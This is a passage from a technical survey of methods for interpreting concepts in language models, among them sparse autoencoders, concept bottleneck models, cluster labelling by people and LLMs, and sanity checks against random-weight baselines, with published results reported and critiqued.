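Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one excerpt contains. The algorithm chooses U and W to minimise the total squared difference between A and U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in either matrix.

Suppose the direction for praise of the cast is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for complaints about the plot is (0, 1, 1). A review with 1.5 units of the first and 0.5 of the second has the vector (3, 0.5, 2). K-means solves the same problem but requires each row of U to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It would therefore replace this review's vector with one cluster centre and lose how much of each concept the review contains.

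Because no values can be negative, concepts can only add to one another. Without this rule, the algorithm could describe a review as a large amount of one concept minus a large amount of another, which is hard to interpret. A must also have no negative entries, so the researchers added a step to their RoBERTa classifiers that replaces negative values with zero.

To find out which concepts the classifier uses, Jourdan and colleagues multiply the amounts in U by random masks, rebuild the vectors, and record how the output varies. They rank the concepts by total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given concept, alone or in combination with others. On film reviews, removing concepts in this order affected the classifier's output more quickly than removing them in random order.

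Jourdan and colleagues also compared the concepts with human annotations. They trained a classifier to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, without showing it the ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and taste. Annotators had marked where 994 reviews discuss each of these aspects. With 20 concepts, the best match for each aspect reached an average F1 score of 47 out of 100, compared with 41 for ConRAT, the best competing method. (F1 combines the share of marked passages that a concept covers with the share of the concept's passages that are marked.) The score was 69 for appearance and 32 for palate. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the best-matching concepts were picked using the same annotated reviews. Jourdan and colleagues named the concepts by hand, and they point out that another person might choose other names.

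### Sparse autoencoders

COCKATIEL describes a class with 10 or 20 concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and describes each vector with a few of them. One reason to learn so many is that a language model seems to store more concepts than it has neurons. Single neurons therefore often respond to several unrelated things, as Feldhus and Kopf explain.

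An SAE has two parts. For a vector x, which may be a token representation or a document embedding, the encoder computes the amount of every feature:

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

The matrix E has one row per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these amounts:

x̂ = Wa + c

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

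loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of every feature, which makes most amounts zero. For a single feature whose direction has length 1, with λ = 1, the loss is lowest at an amount of 2.5 if x extends 3 units along that direction. If x extends only 0.4 units, the best amount is 0. The penalty therefore removes weak contributions and somewhat understates strong ones. Many newer SAEs avoid this understatement by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest amounts.

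The decoder works like U Wᵀ in COCKATIEL, except that its directions may contain negative numbers. The encoder is the larger change because it computes the amounts for a new text in one step, whereas matrix factorisation solves a small optimisation problem for each text. SAEs can therefore process very large collections. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) trained one on embeddings of 480 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. It has 49,152 features and uses 32 of them per passage on average. The features account for 78.5% of the variation in the embeddings, so descriptions based on them omit the rest.

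### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. Feldhus and Kopf describe the usual way to name them, a method first developed for single neurons. Researchers run many texts through the model, pick out the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". According to Feldhus and Kopf, such labels are often too broad and can change with the prompt or with the model that writes them.

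Texts that do not activate the feature can help narrow its label. Suppose the passages that activate it most strongly all come from film reviews that praise the cast. The label "film reviews" fits them all. Also showing the language model film reviews that praise the music and do not activate the feature can lead it to the narrower label "praise for the cast".

Non-activating texts are also necessary for checking the label. In one common test, a second language model receives only the label and new texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. The auto-interpretability score measures how well it does. If every new text activated the feature, even the label "English text" would score perfectly. In another version, the second model instead predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and researchers correlate the predictions with the true values. Both tests measure how well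 the label predicts the feature's activity, not whether the model being explained uses the feature.

### The SAE loss as a topic model

Girrbach and Akata propose treating SAE features as topics, whereas researchers usually describe them as parts of a model's internal computation. A topic model is a statistical model of how a collection of documents could have been generated, in which each document mixes several themes. The best-known example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. Girrbach and Akata define a version for embeddings, the continuous topic model. The table compares how the two models generate a document.

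| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw the document's mixture of topics, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution | Draw θ in the same way |
| 2 | Draw the number of words from a Poisson distribution | Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution |
| 3 | For each word, draw a topic according to θ | For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ |
| 4 | Draw a word from that topic's list of word probabilities | Draw a direction close to that topic's mean direction, and a positive strength from a Gamma distribution, then multiply them |
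| 5 | Count the words | Add up the contributions and some random noise |

A Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that sum to 1, such as 70% acting and 30% plot. A review with this mixture would get about 70% of its words from the acting topic under LDA. In the continuous model, its embedding would be the sum of many small vectors, about 70% of which point roughly in the direction for acting.

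A reader of the finished embedding doesn't know the amounts and has to infer them. The derivation shows that the most probable amounts are those that minimise the SAE loss, under three assumptions:

1. The number of contributions grows without limit while each one shrinks, so that their total stays finite.
2. All contributions from a topic point exactly along its mean direction.
3. Given the mixture θ, the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another.

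With the second assumption, we can add up the contributions topic by topic. If a_k is the total strength of topic k and the columns of W are the topic directions, the embedding D equals Wa plus noise. Wa is the SAE decoder without its constant term. The most probable strengths are those that best balance how well they explain D with how likely they were before anyone saw D.

Since the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the first consideration gives the squared error divided by 2σ². For the second, the model treats an embedding as an overall strength, s, multiplied by a mixture, θ. The first and third assumptions give s a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate β, which adds βs + (1 − κ) log s to the loss. The Dirichlet distribution adds a term (1 − α_k) log θ_k for each topic, where α_k controls how much of topic k documents tend to have. If κ and every α_k equal 1, all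 the logarithms disappear. The overall strength s is the sum of the amounts, so what remains is

loss(a) = ‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into the usual SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²β. The penalty should therefore be larger when embeddings are noisier or when topics tend to be weak.

The weakest step in Girrbach and Akata's argument is replacing the many small contributions with a single mixture θ. This step relies on κ being large, because a document's actual topic shares stay close to θ only for large κ. But they later set κ to 1, where the shares can differ widely from θ. The final formula is correct for the simplified model, but at that value the simplified model is a poor approximation of the process described in the table. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of features, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a limit on the number of active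 topics. Finding the most probable set of topics exactly then takes too much computation, so the encoder's choice serves as an approximation.

One can therefore reasonably treat SAE features as thematic components that combine in different amounts to make up an embedding. However, a "topic" in this sense is any direction that recurs. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that an SAE may represent these alongside themes. A feature for the "NAME_" placeholders in LMSYS-Chat-1M would fit the topic model just as well as a feature for cooking.

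Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are thematic components "rather than steerable directions", and they cite studies in which steering with SAE features failed. But the derivation only covers how to rebuild an embedding, not the language model's later output, so it can't show whether a feature controls that output. Testing this requires an experiment on the model, and a separate test is needed to find out whether a second training run would produce the same features.

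### Merging features into topics

An SAE with thousands of features is too detailed to summarize a collection. Girrbach and Akata therefore add two steps that leave the trained SAE unchanged, and call the result SAE-TM.

The first step gives every feature a list of word probabilities. For each text, they divide the amounts by their sum to get the share of every feature. They then fit the word probabilities so that the mixture predicts the text's words as well as possible:

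P(word | text) = 0.3 × P(word in general) + 0.7 × Σ share_k × P(word | feature k)

The first term accounts for words that are common everywhere, so that the features don't have to.

The second step merges the features. Each feature's vector is the average of the vectors of its most probable words, weighted by their probabilities. K-means groups these vectors into as many topics as the user wants, and frequent features have more influence on the cluster centres. A merged topic's word probabilities are the average of its features' word probabilities, weighted by how common each feature is. If a feature with an average share of 3% gives "actor" a probability of 0.10, and another with a share of 1% gives it 0.02, the merged topic gives it 0.08. A user can change the number of topics without retraining the SAE. K-means groups features, not texts, so a text can still belong to several topics.

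Girrbach and Akata compared SAE-TM with eight other topic models on news, reviews and tweets. They gave Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and asked it to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, Phi-4 found the intruder 54% of the time for SAE-TM and 45% for the best competitor. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

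These averages over five datasets are partly due to competing models failing on some of the datasets. CombinedTM, which also uses embeddings, scored about 17% on tweets, where its topics were nearly identical to one another. On restaurant reviews, however, it beat SAE-TM for four of the five topic counts tested. The comparison left out BERTopic, a popular method that clusters document embeddings, because BERTopic gives each document at most one topic. The results therefore don't show whether describing a text by several topics works better than assigning it to one.

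Topics with coherent words may also describe individual texts badly. Another test used Phi-4 to rate whether each active topic was relevant to its text, one topic at a time. Phi-4 rated 38% of the active topics from SAE-TM as relevant, compared with 29% for the best competitor. Some of the others may have been relevant but too broad for Phi-4 to recognise. Even so, an active topic is weak evidence that a text is about that theme, and Girrbach and Akata note that a feature's strength does not always match its importance.

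### Forcing the prediction through concepts

All the methods so far explain a model after its training. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, has the explanation built in. One layer computes a score for each named concept, and a final linear layer sees only these scores:

class score = w₁ × (score of concept 1) + w₂ × (score of concept 2) + …

A reader can see how much each concept contributed and can correct a score to check how the prediction changes. The design guarantees that the prediction depends on the concept scores, but a score may measure something other than what its name describes. The scores can carry extra information that helps with the task, which researchers call leakage. For example, small differences in the score for "praise for the cast" might encode information about the plot that the final layer can use.

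The original design needs people to list and label the concepts. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduces CT-CBM, which automates this for text. A small language model identifies the topics in each text, and a clustering algorithm merges similar ones, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". The method then ranks the candidate concepts by their importance to an existing classifier and by how easily a linear rule can detect them in the classifier's vectors. It starts with a set of concepts that covers at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds.

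To decide when to stop adding concepts, CT-CBM also trains a version with a residual layer, a side channel that carries information outside the named concepts. When the version without this layer performs at least 95% as well as the version with it, CT-CBM stops and removes the layer.

On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, CT-CBM used 12 concepts and classified 90.6% of the texts correctly, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary BERT classifier. C3M, an earlier bottleneck method, used 41 concepts and reached 90.1%. On medical abstracts, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 56.7%, so the bottleneck lost information that the classifier needed. CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately than C3M on AG News (F1 scores of 74.5 and 68.8), but CT-CBM had picked its concepts partly because they were easy to detect, while C3M had to detect all 41. When both methods used the concepts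 CT-CBM had generated itself, CT-CBM scored 52.1 on AG News and C3M scored 54.8.

An example from Bhan and colleagues shows why accurate detection matters. Replacing "stock" with "man" in a news text changed the prediction from "Business" to "Sport". In the bottleneck's concept scores, the text lost "Financial terms related to money" and gained "Acronyms/initials". The first change makes sense, but "man" is not an acronym. The explanation correctly identifies the score that changed the prediction, but the score's name is misleading. In this model, "Acronyms/initials" may partly stand for something else that is common in sports news, which would make it a dataset artefact.

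*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier that learns its own concepts, then makes those concepts easier to name. The method, ECO-Concept, starts with 20 random vectors, one for each concept. A step called slot attention divides each token of a text among these vectors, so that each token goes mainly to a few concepts. The final layer's only input is the total attention each concept receives. Two extra terms in the loss push each concept toward similar content in different texts, and different concepts toward different content.

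Concepts found this way can be useful for the task but make little sense to a reader, so ECO-Concept includes the labelling test in training. GPT-4o describes each concept from ten strong examples, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini uses only the description to highlight matching words in new texts. The difference between these highlights and the concept's actual attention is added to the loss, with more weight on important concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, training reduces that concept's activity.

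On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier or up to 1.5 percentage points more accurate. A classifier can therefore use readable concepts without losing accuracy, at least on tasks such as rating reviews and sorting news. However, the explanation applies only to the newly trained classifier and does not show which concepts the ordinary one uses. Because language models helped to shape the concepts, a language model's good score for readability is weaker evidence than the judgement of people who took no part in the training.

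## Whether people and language models can read the clusters

The most direct way to find out whether a cluster means anything is to ask people what its members have in common. Dalvi and colleagues did this in 2022 with the clusters from BERT's last layer. Reading clusters is slow, so they picked 279 of the 1,000 at random. Three annotators looked at each cluster's words alongside the sentences they came from.

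The annotators answered two questions: whether the cluster was meaningful, and whether it would form a meaningful group with its nearest neighbour in the tree. When they answered yes, they chose a label from a shared list or added a new one. The list started empty and grew with each round.

The annotators judged 243 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. When they considered 187 clusters together with their neighbours, 142 (76%) still formed a meaningful group. They used 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word forms and one sentence structure. For example, BERT separated land animals from sea and flying animals, and grouped references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in their own cluster.

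Agreement on the first question, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61. Kappa discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high when most answers are the same. If each annotator said yes to 87% of the clusters and no to the rest, two of them would agree on about 77% by chance. A kappa of 0.61 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 91%. This kappa counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, but with these numbers, when one annotator called a cluster meaningless, a second would have agreed only about two times in three.

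A label that everyone accepts may not be the only one that fits. Dalvi and colleagues read the cluster of female relatives and domestic jobs as a group of feminine roles, and concluded that BERT had learned from its training text to associate these jobs with women. "Home and family" would fit the same words and also explain the stray "housekeeping" from the headline about welfare staff. One way to decide between the two labels is to check which clusters contain "uncle" and "butler", since those words fit only "home and family".

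The study also showed annotators only real clusters, so nobody knows how many random groups of words they would have called meaningful. People do find patterns even in randomly chosen sentences.

### Matching clusters to known categories

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing lists of linguistic categories, a method that needs no annotator. The table gives the number of matches in BERT's last layer. A cluster matches a category if at least 90% of its tokens belong to it, and one cluster can appear in several rows.

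| Categories | Matching clusters (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capital letters | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as types of name | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical roles (CCG) | 87 |
| Position in a phrase | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared string of letters | 20 |
| Psychological word lists (LIWC) | 15 |
| Suffixes | 5 |

A cluster is unlikely to match by chance. If 30% of all tokens were plural nouns, a random group of 20 tokens would include 18 or more of them less than once in ten million draws. Unlike the annotation study, the measure therefore has some protection against imagined patterns. However, a cluster that repeats a single noun also matches, so Hawasly and colleagues later counted only clusters with more than five different words. The measure is also somewhat circular, because Dalvi and colleagues assigned the parts of speech and the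 other grammatical and semantic tags using classifiers built on BERT, and these classifiers may share BERT's way of dividing up words.

In the same layer, most matches concern grammar or capital letters, while most of the annotators' labels concern meaning. The lists have no entry for many of the things the annotators recognised, such as ice-hockey teams.

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to seven models under the name ConceptX, which the same research group also gave to its annotation tool. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in the multilingual model XLM-R. It was 47.2% for the BERT model in the earlier study.

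A higher share of matches does not mean that a model's clusters are richer in meaning. Multilingual models split words into smaller pieces than single-language models do, because one vocabulary has to serve all the languages, so many of their clusters contain words with the same string of letters. A higher share also does not mean that a model is more capable, since XLNet does better than BERT on a standard set of language tasks but had fewer matches.

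As Dalvi and colleagues had seen in BERT, matches for spelling and WordNet were mostly in the lower layers, and matches for grammar were higher up. Because this order also appeared in other models, it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one training run. However, all seven models processed the same kind of news text.

### Clusters that match nothing

About half of BERT's clusters match none of the categories. Some may be concepts that the lists lack, others may be noise, and others may have a clear theme that cuts across the categories. For example, a cluster of 17 nouns and three verbs about cooking would fail the 90% rule because only 85% of its tokens are nouns, but a reader would still recognise the theme. Sajjad and colleagues report many clusters that combine several properties in this way, so no single category explains them.

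The annotation study suggests that noise accounts for less than half of the clusters that match no category. Annotators could read 87% of clusters, while only 47% match a category. This gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different layers and different selections of words.

The clusters that nobody could read are harder to assess. If BERT encodes relations that people cannot see, having more people examine the clusters won't reveal them. A language model might identify relations that the three annotators missed.

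### Labels from a language model

In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) asked ChatGPT to label BERT's clusters. Annotators found 90.7% of the labels acceptable. ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable in the earlier study.

The result for the 26 clusters has two possible explanations. ChatGPT was trained on far more text than any annotator has read, so it may recognise a list of obscure footballers or villages. It also produces a plausible phrase for almost any input, and a reader who has seen the phrase tends to notice the members that fit. Accepting a label is easier than coming up with one, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

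Whether people and language models can read the clusters matters more now that language models do more of the annotating and judging. Sharma and colleagues had both people and a language model annotate their clusters of program code, and Yu and colleagues used language models to judge whether the concepts from their learned codebook were interpretable.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test, which Girrbach and Akata used on lists of topic words, avoids the problem because the judge never sees a label. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) applied it to whole sentences from Goodreads book reviews.

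For each book, the reviews were split into sentences, and the sentence embeddings were clustered with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups embeddings in dense regions and leaves out the rest. GPT-4.1 was then given four sentences from one cluster and one intruder from outside it, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
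|---|---|---|
| Four sentences near the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Four random sentences | 77.4% | 72.4% |

All four results are far above chance, so a reader can pick up the clusters' content without a label. It made little difference whether the intruder came from a neighbouring cluster, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 17 to 22 percentage points when the four sentences came from anywhere in the cluster instead of its centre. Majer and colleagues, like many others, had a language model label each cluster from the sentences closest to its centre. Such labels may therefore describe the centre better than the rest of the cluster. The test did not include the sentences that HDBSCAN left out of the clusters.

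Some of the wrong answers were GPT-4.1's mistakes. Among disappointed comments such as "This turned out to be a dud", it overlooked a sentence that called the first 300 pages riveting and picked a joke about the reviewer's brain. Other wrong answers were due to flaws in the clusters. In one group of recommendations, GPT-4.1 picked a sentence by a reviewer who did not understand why the book was on so many lists of top reads. The algorithm had grouped this sentence with the others by topic, despite its opposite attitude. The accuracy therefore understates how well GPT-4.1 recognizes a sentence that doesn't belong. It also somewhat overstates how uniform the clusters are, because GPT-4.1 can still answer correctly on a mixed cluster when the odd sentence isn't in the sample.

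### Labels that tell clusters apart

A label can be accurate but useless for telling clusters apart, as "film reviews" would be in a collection of film reviews. Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, say such a label lacks across-label validity. The problem arises because a language model usually labels each cluster without information about the others.

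Murray and colleagues worked with 15,000 papers in each of four fields, including plant biology and artificial intelligence. They prompted a GPT model to label each cluster from its 12 most distinctive terms, three most frequent journals and three most cited papers. A program then checked the whole set of labels and rejected duplicates, as well as any label whose embedding was closer to a summary of another cluster's terms than to a summary of its own cluster's terms. The model was told to replace the rejected labels and avoid the old ones, for up to ten rounds.

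When the prompt contained only the titles of the most cited papers, more labels were too vague. In one cancer-research cluster, cardiology terms were common throughout, but the most cited papers did not mention them.

One test measured whether readers could use the labels. Annotators looked at a cluster's journals and top papers and chose its label from four in the same field, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly for 78% to 90% of clusters, depending on the field. When they chose among plain lists of 12 terms instead of labels, the range was 70% to 94%. They did better with the lists in three of the four fields, partly through simple word matching. They reported looking for a word such as "abscisic" in both the list and a paper's title.

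The test conditions were favourable because the wrong labels came from random clusters rather than the most similar ones, the language model had seen the same titles when it wrote the labels, and the annotators were authors of the paper. Two annotators labelled the same 50 clusters and agreed on 38.

In *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, Miller and Alexander (2025) divided Twitter users' short self-descriptions into between 2 and 50 clusters and had Google's Gemini Pro name each cluster. They then gave Gemini Pro one user's description and the full list of names, and it had to pick the name of that user's cluster. Its accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, which is partly inevitable because a longer list contains more wrong answers. It tended to succeed when the description was closer in meaning to its own cluster's name than to any other name.

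Miller and Alexander recommend 16 to 22 clusters for these data, but their evidence for this range is weak. They ran the same test on users sorted into groups at random. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the real clusters did better than the random groups at first, peaked at around 20 clusters and then declined. The random groups kept improving as the number of groups grew and eventually caught up. Names for random groups should carry no information about who belongs to them, so this result may reflect the measure more than the clusters.

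The random groups also had names, so a language model's ability to name a group is no evidence that its members have anything in common.

### The Atlas library

The largest attempt to deal with this worry comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a language model, Steerling-8B, that computes part of every output from named concepts. Training it required texts that were already labelled with concepts, so the team built a library of more than 33,000 of them, called Atlas:

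1. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage, which gave nearly 14 million different tags.
2. An embedding model computed a vector for every tag, and K-means sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should end up together.
3. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, on a scale from 1 to 10. A cluster had to reach 9 for tags near its centre, 8 for random tags and 7 for tags at its edge. About 17,000 clusters failed.
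4. Mistral gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description, based on 50 to 100 of its tags. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.

These clusters group tags that a language model wrote to describe what texts contain. Steerling-8B learned to use the clusters after they were made, and they were not found inside it.

Mistral also rated how strongly each concept was present in the passages labelled with it, and 98.0% of the 12.2 million ratings were at least 2 out of 5. This is a low bar, since a 2 means a weak or superficial connection. The average was 3.50. A more important problem is that the same model wrote the tags, filtered the clusters, named them and rated the results. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a model can rate a name as coherent even if no person would have come up with it.

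### Asking people to name the same concepts

They therefore ran a study with people in two phases. For 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in the passages carrying the concept:

lift(word, concept) = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about football and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20. In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. They gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of the 303 responses, a 3 in 27%, and a 1 or 2 in 17%. Agreement was moderate, and for 53% of the concepts the annotators were unanimous about whether the words were coherent.

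The second phase covered 34 of the concepts. Eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written themselves. The names included the Atlas label, two names people had written in the first phase, and the labels of two other concepts as decoys.

| Name | Mean fit (1 to 5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
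| Atlas label | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Decoy with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Decoy from a nearby subject category | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The Atlas label received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for human names. In a direct comparison, it outscored a human name with a probability of 62% (95% interval: 58% to 66%). The low scores for the decoys show that the annotators did not approve of every plausible phrase. The result shows that Mistral's names fit evidence it had not used directly. It does not show that Mistral names clusters better than people do from the same evidence, because Mistral had seen the tags and the people had not.

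Madsen and colleagues also checked whether Mistral's lead over people depended on the words. They argue that if Mistral simply invented good-sounding names, its lead would be about the same for clear and unclear lists. The lead was 0.22 points for the least coherent concepts and just over 0.5 for the others, which supports their view that the names follow real structure. A more direct test would have been to have Mistral name some random groups of tags and include them in the study. Every concept had already passed the coherence filter, so the results can't show what happens when a group is meaningless.

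The sample is also small for a library of this size. It contained ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject branches and ten from the rest, although science alone makes up 38% of the library. The 17% of responses indicating no clear concept therefore can't serve as an estimate for Atlas as a whole. Some lists required specialist knowledge that the annotators may have lacked. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the study supports their way of naming concepts but does not verify each concept.

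### Readable for the wrong reason

Miller and Alexander describe a hypothetical collection of tweets about the weather in which a bot has posted "Check the weather app" many times. The bot's tweets form a tight cluster that would pass every test in this section. Anyone could name it, an intruder would stand out, and no other cluster would have the same label. But the cluster exists because one automated account got into the collection, and it would probably be missing from a collection made a month later. A researcher would only discover this by looking at who posted the tweets or repeating the analysis on other data.

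Being able to read a cluster also doesn't show what the model does with it. Three annotators can agree on a name for the cluster of words like "aunt" and "housekeeper", but BERT may not use that grouping to predict words. A readable cluster may not even reflect anything the model has learned, because networks with random weights can also score high on automatic tests of readability.

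## Whether random models and new seeds give the same picture

If a language model with random weights gives features that are just as readable, then readability is not evidence that a model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

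- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- two versions with random numbers in place of the trained weights, one of which kept the trained vectors that the model looks up for each token
- a control in which the model was trained, but every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so "bank" never entered the model with the same vector twice

Llama-3.1-70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and also performed the test for the auto-interpretability score. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. The result depends on model size, since the random versions scored clearly lower in the smallest model. A 2023 study that Heap and colleagues cite also found a clear gap in single-layer models.

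Features from the trained and random models differed more than their auto-interpretability scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low because most features responded to only one token or a handful. A model needs training to produce a feature for any mention of football, but that feature can get the same score as one for the word "goalkeeper".

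### How a random model preserves the structure of a text

A model with random weights still gives the same token the same starting vector every time. Suppose that a vector x is a sum of a few concept directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists the amounts, most of them zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the amounts in z the same. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find features that activate on the same texts as before. Real models also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, a small random network preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it. They leave open whether preserving or sharpening matters more in a full language model. The control fits this explanation, since the scores fell to chance once tokens no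 longer had consistent vectors.

The same thing happens with other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. This result is less surprising than the salmon one, because "awful" and "superb" still have different vectors in a random model.

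A readable feature from a random model may describe the texts correctly, though a simple word count would probably find the same pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every result with one from a randomised model. For narrower questions, it suggests other comparisons, such as with a model from partway through training.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 features, and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

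1. **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
2. **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
3. **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random, so training can only adjust how strong a response must be to activate a feature, and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

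The baselines reached an auto-interpretability score of 0.87, and the trained SAE reached 0.90. The table gives the other results for one common SAE design, BatchTopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's vectors that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts (guessing gives 0.50). Causal editing swaps feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit should make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

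| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near ties of 0.69 against 0.72 and 0.73 against 0.72 come from different baselines, and no baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated such tests on an unchanged SAE from the same layer of the same model, and found that a difference between two scores was reliable only above about 0.016 on interpretability and 0.035 on sparse probing. By that standard, the trained SAE's lead is reliable on interpretability but doubtful on probing. The difference in causal editing is much smaller than the variation between Korznikov and colleagues'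 training runs. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so training usually helps, but often not by much.

The baselines are also only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training can still change it considerably. Both decoder baselines also have a fully trained encoder. The interpretability score depends only on which texts activate a feature, which the encoder determines, so a random decoder is a weak control for interpretability. The frozen encoder is a stricter control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

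Even so, the results weaken the case for relying on these scores. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. They suggest that among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. A good score for the best feature in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence about the other features.

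### A test with known answers

With a real model, nobody knows which directions an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active in each vector. To imitate the mix of common and rare concepts in real text, they made some directions active in 6% of the vectors and others in only about three in a million. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

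All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can thus reproduce its input fairly well even when most of the directions it learns are wrong. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every vector, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

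TopK's advantage may be limited to artificial data. On Gemma's real vectors, the gap between frozen and trained versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs. The artificial directions were also independent of one another, whereas real themes tend to occur together. The finding about rare directions is more worrying for surveys of a corpus, because a theme that appears in very few texts could be missing from the dictionary even when the reconstruction looks good.

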